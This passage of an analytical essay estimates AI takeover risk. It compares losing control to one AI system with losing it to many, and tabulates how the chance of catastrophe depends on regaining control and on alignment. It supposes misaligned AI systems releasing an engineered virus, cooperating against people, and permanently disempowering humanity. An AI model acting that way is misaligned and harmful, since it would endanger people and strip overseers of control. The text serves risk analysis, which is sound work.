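If people lost control to a single AI system, the outcome would depend entirely on whether that system was aligned. Carlsmith thinks people could be permanently disempowered whether control passes to one system or many, just as chimpanzees are at our mercy even though no single human rules the world.

Suppose that ten AI systems share power and each has a 70% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. At least one of them is almost certainly aligned, but there is only about a 3% chance that they all are. Having ten systems would be far safer than having one if a single aligned system could protect people from the rest, but far more dangerous if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered virus.

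The systems probably wouldn't be independent, either. Companies use similar training methods and learn from one another, so their systems might all share the same flaw. If all ten were copies of the same model, there would be a 70% chance that all were aligned and a 30% chance that none were. Both outcomes would be less likely if the systems were independent.

AI systems with different goals might compete, which could give people some room to bargain. They might also cooperate against people, or damage the world in a fight that had nothing to do with humans, just as human wars have destroyed forests where chimpanzees live. Whether many systems would be safer than one depends on how easily one of them could do irreparable harm compared with how easily the others could prevent it.

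### How far apart reasonable estimates can be

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the chance of catastrophe depends on reversibility and alignment. It assumes that if people regain control, they do so in time to avoid a catastrophe. If they never regain it, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 5% with aligned AI and 90% with misaligned AI.

| Chance that people regain control | Chance that the AI is aligned if they don't | Chance of catastrophe after losing control |
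|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 28.5% |
| 70% | 50% | about 14% |
| 40% | 90% | about 8% |
| 10% | 10% | about 73% |

With a 50% chance of losing control, the overall risk would range from about 4% to 37%. Carlsmith's 95% is above all of these because he assumes that people never regain control and that the AI is misaligned. Davidson's tenfold estimate doesn't help to choose between the rows, since it is mainly about whether people would lose control.

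Countries could help narrow this range by testing whether their essential services could run without AI, and researchers could help by looking for ways to check an AI system's aims that don't rely on its behaviour in tests. Evidence that people could regain control would lower the estimate even without evidence that AI was aligned, and vice versa. But no experiment could show whether a comfortable future without human control is a catastrophe, and someone who thinks it is should replace the 5% in this calculation with a number close to 100%.
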